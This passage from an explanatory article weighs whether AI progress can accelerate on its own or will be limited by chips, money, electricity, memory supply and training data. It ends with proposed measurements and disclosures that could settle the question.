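Progress on Epoch's index has been linear, but companies have needed exponentially more of almost every input to sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. This is expected on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't show that progress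 is slowing, but it does show that progress has depended on rapidly growing inputs.

If chips and algorithms each contribute about half of the 15 points a year, stopping the growth in chips would cut progress to around 7 or 8 points a year. METR's time horizon would then double about every six and a half months instead of every three. Progress in algorithms would probably slow too, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

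Money is the most obvious limit. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. If that growth rate continued, their annual investment would reach about $12.6 trillion in 2031, roughly a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Investors could not sustain that spending for long unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

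Electricity is another constraint. If computing grows 3.3-fold a year while chips become 40% more efficient, demand for power grows about 2.4-fold a year, or more than 70-fold in five years. Companies can build data centres faster than utilities can build power stations and transmission lines. Chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which stores data close to the processor. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it, and a new factory takes years to build.

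Forecasters reply that AI revenue buys computers, which lead to better models and more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model, where it makes sustained acceleration easier to reach. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But part of this rise in the growth rate comes from combining the companies' revenue. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would have risen as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, even if neither company was speeding up.

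Training data could also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training material in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. Generating it is much harder for work such as managing people or designing a product they will like. AI's ability to improve algorithms might therefore accelerate rapidly while its progress at most other jobs continues no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it would fall well short of Kurzweil's singularity.

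METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about this. Limits on money and power will probably take longer to matter. The forecasters' best hope is that the feedback loop in AI progress becomes self-sustaining before the inputs stop multiplying, while the sceptics expect growth in the inputs to slow first.

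### What would settle the question

Some measurements could separate the two sides within a few years.

| Measurement | Result that favours a self-sustaining loop | Result that favours the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on a laboratory's pace, judged by outsiders | Keeps rising, to three or four times | Stays below two or falls back |
| Gain in research productivity per point on Epoch's index | Above about 15% | Well below 15% and no longer rising |
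| Best public scores on the index | Rise by 25 to 30 points a year at several companies | Keep rising by about 15 points a year |
| Progress after growth in computing slows | Continues at the same pace or faster | Slows as well |
| Work without clear right answers | Improves about as fast as programming | Falls further behind |

Progress after computing slows is the most telling of these, because heavier spending can't produce it. A laboratory could test for this without waiting for a computing shortage. It could give one research group a fixed number of people and computers for a year, let it use each new AI system as it arrives, and see whether its discoveries speed up.

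Laboratories could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast algorithms are improving, how much of research spending goes to people and to each use of computing, and what proportion of technical advances come from AI. They chose figures they think companies could release without revealing how their models work.
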